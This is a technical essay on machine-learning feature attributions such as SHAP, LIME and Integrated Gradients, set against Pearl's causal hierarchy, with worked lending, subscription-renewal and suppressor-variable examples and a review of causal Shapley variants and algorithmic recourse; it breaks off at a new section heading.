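# Feature attributions, causal explanation, and testing explanation methods on end tasks

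## What feature attributions compute, and what a causal explanation would need

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much that input contributed to one prediction. People use these scores because the most accurate models, neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, perform too many operations for anyone to work out an input's role from their internal numbers. The scores are already used in consumer lending. US law requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the principal reasons, and Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how one American lender derives those reasons from SHAP values, a popular kind of attribution.

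*Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), by the nonprofit FinRegLab and a working group of banks, works through one refused credit application. The applicant has recent late payments on both bank and store cards, has used 101% of the available revolving credit, owes about 124,000 dollars in unsecured debt and went bankrupt within the past five years. After the lender adds up the scores of related inputs, this applicant's bar chart would have four bars: 0.7 for recent delinquencies on credit cards, 0.2 for credit utilization, 0.1 for unsecured balances and 0.1 for the bankruptcy.

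Someone looking at those bars may want to know which items the model used, what would have to change for the model to approve the loan, or what would make the applicant more likely to repay. The third question is about the applicant, not the model. The law's purposes involve more than one of these questions. FinRegLab lists them as discouraging discrimination, correcting errors in credit files, and educating people so they can improve their standing. An applicant who has never missed a payment needs only the answer to the first question to see that the file is wrong. An applicant whose file is accurate needs an answer to one of the other two, but both applicants see the same bars.

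### The arithmetic behind the scores

A model $f$ maps an applicant's inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to an output $f(x)$, here a risk score where higher is worse. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) to compare the applicant with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by analogy with blame, because blaming a cause involves comparing what happened with what happens in its absence. They use an all-black image as the baseline for pictures, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. According to FinRegLab, many lenders use approved applicants as the reference group, while others use all applicants.

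The simplest score is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output moves as input $i$ moves slightly from its present value. It needs no baseline, and it plays the part that a coefficient plays in a linear model. It also misses any effect that has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output.

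Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, as it should be. The scores of all inputs always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

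Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ count as present, and let $D$ be the set of all $d$ inputs. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

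The bracket is the difference that input $i$ makes when it joins the inputs in $S$. The weighted sum is the average of that difference over every order in which one could switch the inputs on. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of ways to estimate these values for machine-learning models. They also showed that, among scores that add up to the prediction, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of consistency conditions. This result holds for a given $v$, and defining $v$ requires deciding what an "absent" input is. One can substitute the baseline's value or average over many substitutes, and the choice matters a good deal below.

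*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one near that input. In its usual linear form, LIME makes many variants of the applicant by switching inputs off, runs $f$ on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the real applicant. It minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the squared error of $g$ as an approximation of $f$, $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting under which this regression returns exactly the Shapley values, but LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and do not produce them.

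For a linear model one can do the sum by hand. Suppose a lender's risk score is

$$f(x) = 1 + 0.4\,(\text{late payments}) + 2\,(\text{share of credit used}) - 0.02\,(\text{income in thousands}).$$

An applicant with 3 late payments, 90% of their credit in use and an income of 50 thousand scores $1 + 1.2 + 1.8 - 1.0 = 3.0$. When $f$ is linear, adding an input changes the score by the same amount whichever other inputs are present, and the gradient is constant along the path. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore both reduce to the weight times the input's difference from the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The table gives these attributions for two invented baselines.

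| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Score | Average of all applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Share of credit used | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.2 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Income (thousands) | −0.02 | 50 | 60 | +0.2 | 40 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | +2.4 | | +1.2 |

Both columns are correct. The average approved applicant scores 0.6 and the average applicant 1.8, and in each column the attributions add up to the gap between that average and this applicant's score. The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, but the explanation changes with the baseline. Compared with approved applicants, the main reason for refusal is credit use, and the applicant's low income counts against them. Compared with all applicants, the main reason is late payments, and the same income counts in their favour. The way the data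 are coded can also change the attributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show that with an all-zeros baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1.

The methods also disagree with each other on nonlinear models. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each number one half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a preference between these results is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), traces such disagreements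 to five choices that a method's user rarely sees: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow from that reference, which variants of the input count as nearby, and (for methods that pass a score backwards through a network's layers) what quantity to preserve. A bar chart of attributions is hard to interpret unless those choices are reported with it.

### Pearl's ladder of causal questions

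None of the formulas above includes a causal term. A classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl helps show what is missing. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels, or rungs, according to the information needed to answer them.

The bottom rung is association, written $P(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of $y$ among cases where we observe $x$. In the loan example, this is the share of past borrowers with three recent late payments who went on to default.

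The middle rung is intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that someone sets the variable to $x$ from outside instead of observing that value. An example of an intervention question is how often borrowers would default if an automatic-payment scheme stopped them from missing card payments.

Counterfactuals, $P(y_x \mid x_0, y_0)$, are at the top. This expression is the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ if the variable had been $x$, given that the variable was in fact $x_0$ and the outcome was $y_0$. An example is the probability that a borrower who missed three payments and then defaulted would have repaid if they had missed none.

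Information from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. The usual obstacle between the first two rungs is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate though neither causes the other. For example, losing a job can make someone both miss card payments and default on a new loan. Late payments would then predict default very well, but an automatic-payment scheme might do little to prevent it. Pearl stresses that more data of the same kind does not help. Answering the question requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. Experiments cannot settle questions on the top rung, because nobody can observe what would have happened to treated people without the treatment.

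The assumptions usually take the form of a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some outside factors. To represent an intervention, one deletes a variable's equation and fixes its value. To answer a counterfactual question, one first works out from the observed facts what the outside factors must have been for this individual, then fixes the variable at its new value and recomputes every variable that depends on it.

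Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that the questions people bring to explanation methods are already causal questions of this sort, and that the field has long disagreed over which method is right because it neglects this. He reduces the questions to six. He puts two about the data on the rung of association: what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it. Two about the model are on the rung of intervention: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two, about a decision, are on the rung of counterfactuals: why the model made it, and why it would have differed had the input been different. Karimi then proves that the true structural causal model suffices to answer all six, and that any other causal model gets at least one wrong.

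Karimi's theorems are less convincing than his sorting of the questions. He defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and his proof of necessity assumes that the six questions can tell any two causal models apart. Together these come close to assuming the conclusion. He anticipates the charge of tautology and responds by comparison with the best classifier possible in principle, which nobody has but which still defines what practical classifiers approximate. The sorting is also open to question, since asking what factors generate the data sounds causal, and by Pearl's own rule association alone could not answer it. Karimi also grants that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases, and that some critics doubt that people reason in structural equations rather than about objects and forces. Still, he seems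 right that someone who asks "Why was I refused?" or "What if I paid off the card?" is not asking for a correlation.

### Causes inside the model and causes in the world

A causal question about a loan can concern either the lender's model, where the inputs determine the output, or the applicant's life, where income, debts and habits affect whether the loan gets repaid. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes the two by writing $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Y$ for the real outcome. In its example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid with a model that looks at symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops changes $\hat{Y}$ and gets in, but the infection, $Y$, is unaffected. The paper calls a favorable change in $\hat{Y}$ acceptance and a favorable change in $Y$ improvement, and it describes advice that achieves only acceptance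 as a recommendation to fool the predictor. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a lending example, in which an applicant opens dummy credit card accounts and raises their credit score without changing their ability to repay.

A model is much easier to investigate than an applicant's finances. Anyone with access to the model can change one input, keep the others fixed, and run it again for the same applicant as many times as they like. No hidden common cause can interfere, so counterfactual questions about a deterministic model are no harder to answer than interventional ones. FinRegLab describes an experiment on the model that lenders can run. They take a refused applicant, replace the late-payment figures with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, and confirm that the score improves and that late payments drop down the list of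 reasons. No comparable experiment is available for the applicant's finances, where paying off one debt may drain savings or change several other inputs at once.

SHAP values can fall on either side of this line, or in between, depending on how they treat absent inputs. Marginal Shapley values replace an absent input with values drawn at random from the baseline group, regardless of the applicant's other characteristics. Chen and colleagues point out that this intervenes on the numbers going into the computer, not on the real quantities they represent. Conditional Shapley values draw the replacement only from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs that are present. They spread credit among correlated inputs, including inputs that the model ignores. In one mortality model that did not use body mass index, conditional values still ranked it as important, because it correlates with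 arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

Marginal values are a better guide than conditional values for someone who wants to change the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports a test on data from a loan company, in which changing the features ranked highest by marginal values cut the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by conditional values. This test again measured the model's prediction, not whether the changes would have helped a borrower repay.

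Keeping the two systems apart also explains how attributions can be called both associational and interventional. Sarpong and Commey class most attributions as associational, and say that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state. Other researchers call marginal Shapley values "interventional", a name that Chen and colleagues avoid as ambiguous. Both descriptions hold if the first is about intervening on the applicant and the second is about intervening on the input file. Even within the model, an attribution is an average over many substitutions, and theorems limit how much such an average reveals about any single change.

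Whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the process that produces repayment depends on what the reader intends to do with it. König and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, meaning a change a person could make to obtain a different decision. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know what the model actually based it on, however foolish, so the explanation must be true to the model. Good advice on recourse must be true to the process that produces repayment, so it may leave out much of what the model does and may need facts the model never saw. Upstart argues that detailed notices make applicants more likely to improve their chances of approval, which is a claim about acceptance rather than repayment.

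### Faithfulness, end tasks and levels of evaluation

One standard for judging an attribution is faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a model that relies on irrelevant features will report those features. It is also hard to measure. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* says this is because real data has no ground truth for explanations, and only simulated data can provide something like it. Karimi would reply that the ground truth exists, in the form of the causal model, but is hard to get at. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the measurement problem in practice. If the model's score falls after the pixels an attribution ranks highest are deleted, the attribution may have been right, or the altered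 image may simply be unlike anything the model saw in training. They found no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or from an artefact of the deletion, so they relied on axioms instead.

The other standard is usefulness for an end task, the concrete job an explanation is meant to help with, such as finding a bug or making a better decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave this idea its usual form by dividing evaluations into three levels.

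- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or refused applicants look for mistakes in their credit files. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by people, as a measure of how much help is possible.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps human subjects but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation they also see the output and say what would have to change to alter it. A cruder variant has them pick the better of two explanations.
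- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for quality, for instance the number of inputs an explanation mentions, or a numerical measure of faithfulness.

The level of an evaluation does not determine whether it tests knowledge of the model or of the world. Forward simulation tests what people have learned about $f$, and someone could do it flawlessly while knowing nothing about why borrowers default. What an application-grounded test measures depends on the task. Spotting an error in a credit file requires knowledge of the model's grounds, while raising the repayment rate requires knowledge of the world. Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality separately, as a property that a system may have or lack, and define it as the requirement that a predicted change in output "will occur in the real system". On their view, an explanation can help someone judge qualitatively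 whether a system meets this requirement, for instance when a mismatch between the explanation and the known causal structure exposes a possible problem.

Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success on the real task as strong evidence for an explanation method because it directly tests what the system is for. They acknowledge that such tests require experts' time and careful experimental design. They recommend using formulas to score explanations mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated, and they leave open which formulas track performance on which tasks. To investigate this, they suggest building a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method and measured performance in each cell, then looking for patterns that would predict which method suits a new task. Every cell would need an experiment in a real application.

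## Why an attribution does not show what causes the outcome in the world

A lender or a doctor often wants to know how changing one of a model's inputs would affect the real outcome. Two small linear examples show how much an attribution can differ from that effect.

### When a hidden cause drives both the feature and the outcome

Suppose that financial strain, $Z$, causes both late card payments, $X$, and losses on a loan, $Y$. All three have a mean of zero. $Y$ equals $Z$, and $X$ equals $Z$ plus independent noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ as $Z$. A lender who cannot observe $Z$ fits a linear model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone. The best slope is

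$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = 0.5,$$

so the model is $f(x) = 0.5x$. For a borrower with $x = 2$ it predicts a loss of 1. With the average borrower as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give late payments a score of $0.5 \times (2 - 0) = 1$.

Now suppose that someone sets $X$ from outside, for instance with an automatic-payment scheme. The borrower's financial strain stays the same, and so does the loss. If $Z$ and the noise follow normal distributions, then in Pearl's notation

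$$E[Y \mid X = 2] = 1, \qquad E[Y \mid do(X = 2)] = 0.$$

The attribution matches the left-hand quantity exactly and bears no relation to the right-hand one.

The model predicts $Y$ from $X$ as well as any linear model can, and the attribution correctly describes what the model does. More data would not show the lender whether late payments cause losses. Suppose that in a different world they do, because the fees use up money that would have gone towards the loan, so that $Y = 0.5X$ plus noise. With suitable variances, this world produces exactly the same joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. The lender would fit the same model and compute the same attribution of 1, but now setting $X$ to 2 would raise the loss by 1. The lender therefore cannot tell from the attribution which world the borrower lives in.

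### When a feature only cancels noise

Late payments do predict losses in that example, but a model can also use a feature that is unrelated to the target. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

Let $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $D$ be an independent disturbance with a mean of zero, and let the model receive $X_1 = Y + D$ and $X_2 = D$. On its own, $X_2$ is useless for predicting $Y$. But the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ predicts $Y$ perfectly, because it uses $X_2$ to subtract the disturbance from $X_1$. If $Y = 1$ and $D = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and their attributions against a baseline of zero are $+4$ and $-3$. Despite its negative attribution, $X_2$ does not lower $Y$, because $Y$ is independent of $X_2$ and changing $X_2$ does not affect it.

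*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then gets an attribution score even though it is unrelated to the disease.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what many popular methods do in a noisier version of the example. There the noise in $X_1$ has standard deviation $s_1$, the suppressor $X_2$ has standard deviation $s_2$, and the correlation between the two is $c$. The best possible classifier weights the two features in the ratio

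$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2},$$

so it uses the suppressor whenever $c$ is not zero. The table summarises their results.

| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME | Slope of the model at, near or on the way to the input | Non-zero |
| SHAP (marginal or conditional) | Average change in prediction as features join | Non-zero |
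| Counterfactual explanation | Nearest input that gets a different decision | Changes the suppressor too |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature | Non-zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their usual spread | Sloping line |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | Zero |
| M-plot | Average prediction among cases that share a value of the feature | Flat line |
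| FIRM | How much the M-plot's curve varies | Zero |
| Shapley value of explained variance, from one fitted model | Share of the variance in $Y$ that the model explains | Zero |

Wilming and colleagues say that the methods that return zero for the suppressor, $x_2$, do so because they explicitly use the correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole reason, since conditional SHAP also uses those correlations but gives $x_2$ a nonzero score. Its average includes cases where $x_1$ is already known, and in those cases $x_2$ carries information about $Y$.

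Looking only at the highest-ranked features does not avoid the problem. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only informative feature. Faithfulness tests that delete features do not expose the problem either. Removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a method that scores the suppressor highly passes the test.

Whether a non-zero score is an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs would reject that definition and count $X_2$ as important. But it is also odd to say that the model "uses $X_2$" in the noise-free example, because the output equals $Y$, which is independent of $X_2$. Changing the disturbance in the real world would change both inputs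 together and leave the prediction unchanged.

Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 simulation study from the same line of research, found that SHAP and several other methods failed to reject them, but it notes that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. Even methods that do reject suppressors can give scores to features that don't affect the outcome. In the lending example, Pattern would still give late payments a positive score because they covary with the prediction, even though changing them has no effect on losses.

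### A worked case from the SHAP project

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a tutorial in the documentation of the SHAP software, warns against reading SHAP's output causally. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues wrote it, including Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP. They simulate 10,000 customers whose subscriptions come up for renewal, so they know the true effect of every feature. They then train XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on eight features and compute SHAP values. The three features with the largest scores are the discount offered, the advertising money spent on the customer, and the number of bugs the customer reported, and all three scores are misleading if read causally.

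| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product use it more, so they meet and report more bugs |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Small and positive | Sales staff give big discounts to customers who seem uninterested |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows heavy use and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
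| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The model splits the credit with the interactions that calls lead to |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | Nothing else in the simulation drives it |

The problem with bugs and discounts comes from the customer's need for the product, which the simulation generates but the model is not given. In the simulation's code, one extra unit of need (about one standard deviation) directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, while a 50% discount, the largest possible, adds less than 0.2. Even a moderate tendency to offer discounts to customers who need the product less is therefore enough to make discounts appear to reduce renewal.

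Advertising is a different case, since the data include both of its causes, monthly use and the time since the last upgrade. XGBoost penalises complexity, so it tends to rely on one feature that summarises several others well, as advertising does. Dillon and colleagues call this the sneakier problem. A manager who heard that bugs increase renewals would suspect a mistake, but it sounds reasonable that advertising increases them, and a company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

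Double machine learning, a technique from causal statistics, can recover the true effect of advertising on renewal. An analyst trains one model to predict advertising from its possible confounders and another to predict renewal from the same confounders, then checks whether the two models' prediction errors are correlated. If advertising caused renewals, they would be. In the tutorial they are not (p = 0.85), which is consistent with the true effect of zero.

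The same technique fails for discounts. It estimates a large negative effect even after controlling for every other measured feature, because it cannot adjust for an unmeasured need. Controlling for too much can also mislead. Sales calls work partly through the interactions they lead to, so controlling for interactions removes part of the effect being measured. The analyst should control for related features that affect the one being studied but not for those it affects, and correlations alone cannot distinguish the two.

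When important confounders are missing from the data, Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment or, if that isn't possible, a partial source of randomness. For example, a company that cannot randomly assign customers to use a new product feature can still email a random subset encouraging them to try it.

### Causal readings by researchers and lay users

Published research often draws conclusions that the scores don't support. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and closely examined 150 that had applied one of them to a model. Of the 150, 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model, and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. Leading journals had published 76% of the papers that drew conclusions about the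 data. One of the papers used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. Another inferred what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

Ragodos and colleagues test whether SHAP and LIME recover marginal effects, meaning how the outcome varies with each feature in the data, which is a weaker requirement than giving causal explanations. They simulate 5,000 loan applicants whose approval depends on a linear score, and train a neural network that classifies 86% of new applicants correctly. For one applicant, a married man of 61 with a credit score of 761, the credit score should matter most and marriage should help slightly. Instead, his record of late payments ranks first by SHAP value, and his marriage counts against him.

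Part of this mismatch comes from misreading what a SHAP value measures. For a linear model, it is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This man has had no late payments in two years, while the average applicant has had about 12, so he gets a large positive score for late payments even though they reduce the chance of approval. Several of the papers in the survey assumed that a positive score means a positive effect, which is wrong here even without a hidden common cause. Ragodos and colleagues find that dividing each score by the difference from the average reduces the problem but does not remove it. The sign for marriage has a different cause. He is married and marriage does help, so either the network learned the wrong relationship or the software estimated its Shapley values badly.

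In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested members of the public using counterfactual explanations rather than attribution scores. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have altered the prediction. In the first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland read about a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some plausibly cause higher pay, such as an advanced degree. Others, such as an office plant, seem irrelevant, and a few, such as renting a penthouse, look more like results of being well paid.

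A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also received an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each factor, everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of a raise. Tešić and Hahn treat the recommendation rating as a measure of causal belief.

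People who saw explanations recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did (both p < 0.001). Seeing the prediction alone did not detectably change recommendations (p = 0.74). It raised people's expectations of how well the factors predict salary, and adding explanations did not raise those expectations further (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would work, without changing how predictive they thought the factors were. The effect on recommendations was small, explaining about 3% of the variance, and did not appear for education and job sector, which people already considered worth acting on.

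A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the three conditions with and without a warning. In the version with the warning, people who received explanations were told that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations concern those correlations and not the causes of higher salaries. Without the warning, explanations again led to stronger recommendations. With it, recommendations fell (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. However, they did not fall to the level of a control group that had received a general warning about correlation, according to the pairwise tests in the study's 2022 preprint (p = 0.002). Both experiments used one familiar topic and invented explanations, and a bar chart of scores might have a weaker effect than a sentence about what would have happened "if Tom had".

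### Adding a causal graph to the Shapley value

Several researchers have tried to fix the Shapley value by adding a graph with arrows from causes to effects among the features. Their methods use the graph in different ways.

Ordinary Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can join. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) introduced a variant that usually keeps only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for the information it gives about the features that follow. The method does not need a complete causal graph. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, race and native country precede all other features, such as occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest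 asymmetric one, because it helps to predict so many of the later features.

Causal Shapley values, from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the treatment of absent features instead. When the features in a set $S$ are present, the method computes

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

the average prediction if someone set those features to their observed values and the rest responded as the graph implies. This requires the user to state the order of the features and, for features on an equal footing, whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause.

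Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, $f(x) = x_2$, although it also receives the season, $x_1$. Let both have a mean of zero, let the expected temperature be half of $x_1$, and consider a day with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The table gives the scores for season and temperature under two assumptions about why they correlate. (A hidden common cause is implausible for the seasons, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of features.)

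| Method | Season causes temperature | A hidden cause drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 3 |

The two columns use the same data and model. Only the causal Shapley value gives the season credit when changing the season would affect the temperature and no credit when it would not. Using real data from Washington, D.C., Heskes and colleagues compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees and with similar predicted rentals. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days. Causal values also credited the season, which reflects that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

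*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. Wang and colleagues object that the other methods either give all the credit to the earliest cause or make causes and effects share it. In Shapley Flow, the credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out, so a user can trace both the direct influence of age on predicted mortality and its influence through blood pressure. For one person in their health data, conditional SHAP gave age a score of −0.26, as if being older were protective, while marginal SHAP gave 0.10 and the asymmetric value was 0.16. In tests on linear models, Shapley Flow recovered direct and indirect effects without error. But those tests assumed the graph was correct, and Wang and colleagues describe their own graph of the health data as an oversimplification for illustration.

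None of these methods solves the lending example at the start of this section. That model's only input is late payments, so there are no features to reorder and no other feature that could respond to a change in it. Every variant returns a score of 1 because it divides up the prediction $f(x)$, not the outcome $Y$. A graph can help with suppressors. In the example with inputs 4 and 3, marginal SHAP gives $+4$ and $-3$, and causal Shapley values give $+2.5$ and $-1.5$. The asymmetric version, with the disturbance ordered before the reading it distorts, gives $+1$ and $0$. Those are the right scores for identifying which feature carries information about $Y$.

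### Causal recourse

A graph is more directly useful for advice on recourse. The simplest approach is to search for the closest input that the model would accept. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can go wrong. Their applicant earns 75,000 dollars, has 25,000 in the bank, and gets a loan only if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} \geq 225{,}000.$$

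The applicant's total is 200,000. Treating the two inputs separately, a search would return a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, so that the balance equals $0.3 \times \text{salary} + U$, where $U$ stands for everything else that affects it. For this applicant, $U$ is 2,500. If the salary rises to 85,000, the balance rises to 28,000 and the total reaches exactly 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of 10,000 dollars rather than the 25,000 found by the search.

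This is Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues use it to look for the easiest set of actions that changes the decision. They prove that the simple search is guaranteed to work in general only if the changed features don't affect other features. Ignoring such effects can also make advice fail outright. In another of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude, but the air there is colder, so the predicted yield may be no better than before.

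This approach requires a lot of causal knowledge. Karimi and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the equations linking the features are fully known. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that later work proved recourse cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model. It also describes a weaker version for people who know only the causal graph, which finds actions that succeed with high probability. Even a perfect causal model of the features guarantees only that the lender's decision will change. Finding actions that make repayment more likely also requires knowing what causes repayment.

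The trained model does not determine the causal graph. It contains a rule for turning inputs into a prediction, and the lending example showed that the same rule can arise from different causal structures. Similarly, Heskes and colleagues describe four causal structures that all produce the same joint distribution of the features. Some algorithms try to infer a graph from data, but Frye and colleagues note that their performance varies widely. In practice, the arrows come from experiments or knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that a person's occupation does not affect their age. Any mistake in the graph carries over into the scores. The R and Python package *shapr*, described in 2025, computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values only after the user specifies the causal order. For causal values, the user must also specify where there may be hidden common causes.

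### The reply that attributions only describe the model

Defenders of attributions can answer that these scores are meant only to describe the model. Heskes and colleagues report a careful version of this view from Dominik Janzing and co-authors, who argue that if the aim is to explain the algorithm, the relevant interventions are on its input numbers. Marginal Shapley values already describe those interventions, so on this view a graph of the outside world is unnecessary.

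This reply is correct about the examples above. Changing the late-payment entry from 0 to 2 raises the prediction by 1, and editing only the suppressor changes the perfect classifier's output. Knowing how the inputs affect the model's output is enough for someone contesting a decision. A company that only wants to forecast its revenue doesn't need to know why customers who report bugs renew more often, as long as they continue to do so.

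The reply does not cover many of the purposes for which people promote attributions. Haufe and colleagues list checking models for faults, making scientific discoveries and finding targets for intervention, and they argue that all of these require information about how the data arose. This is less obvious for checking models than for the other two, and they illustrate it with a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using sex to predict job performance, which would worry a regulator. Or it might be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another input, such as a test score, so that its output depends less on sex than it otherwise would. Even an accurate attribution can leave the regulator unable to tell which of these the model is doing.

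The reply also assumes that an attribution describes the model well. This is true of the linear models in these examples, because one weight per feature captures everything the model does, but most models that people want explained are not linear.

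## What theorems say an attribution reveals about the model

A nonlinear model's response to a change in one input can depend on that input's starting value and on the other inputs, so one score per input must leave out some information about the model. Mathematicians have worked out what is lost, and for which models.

### Setting a model's inputs at will

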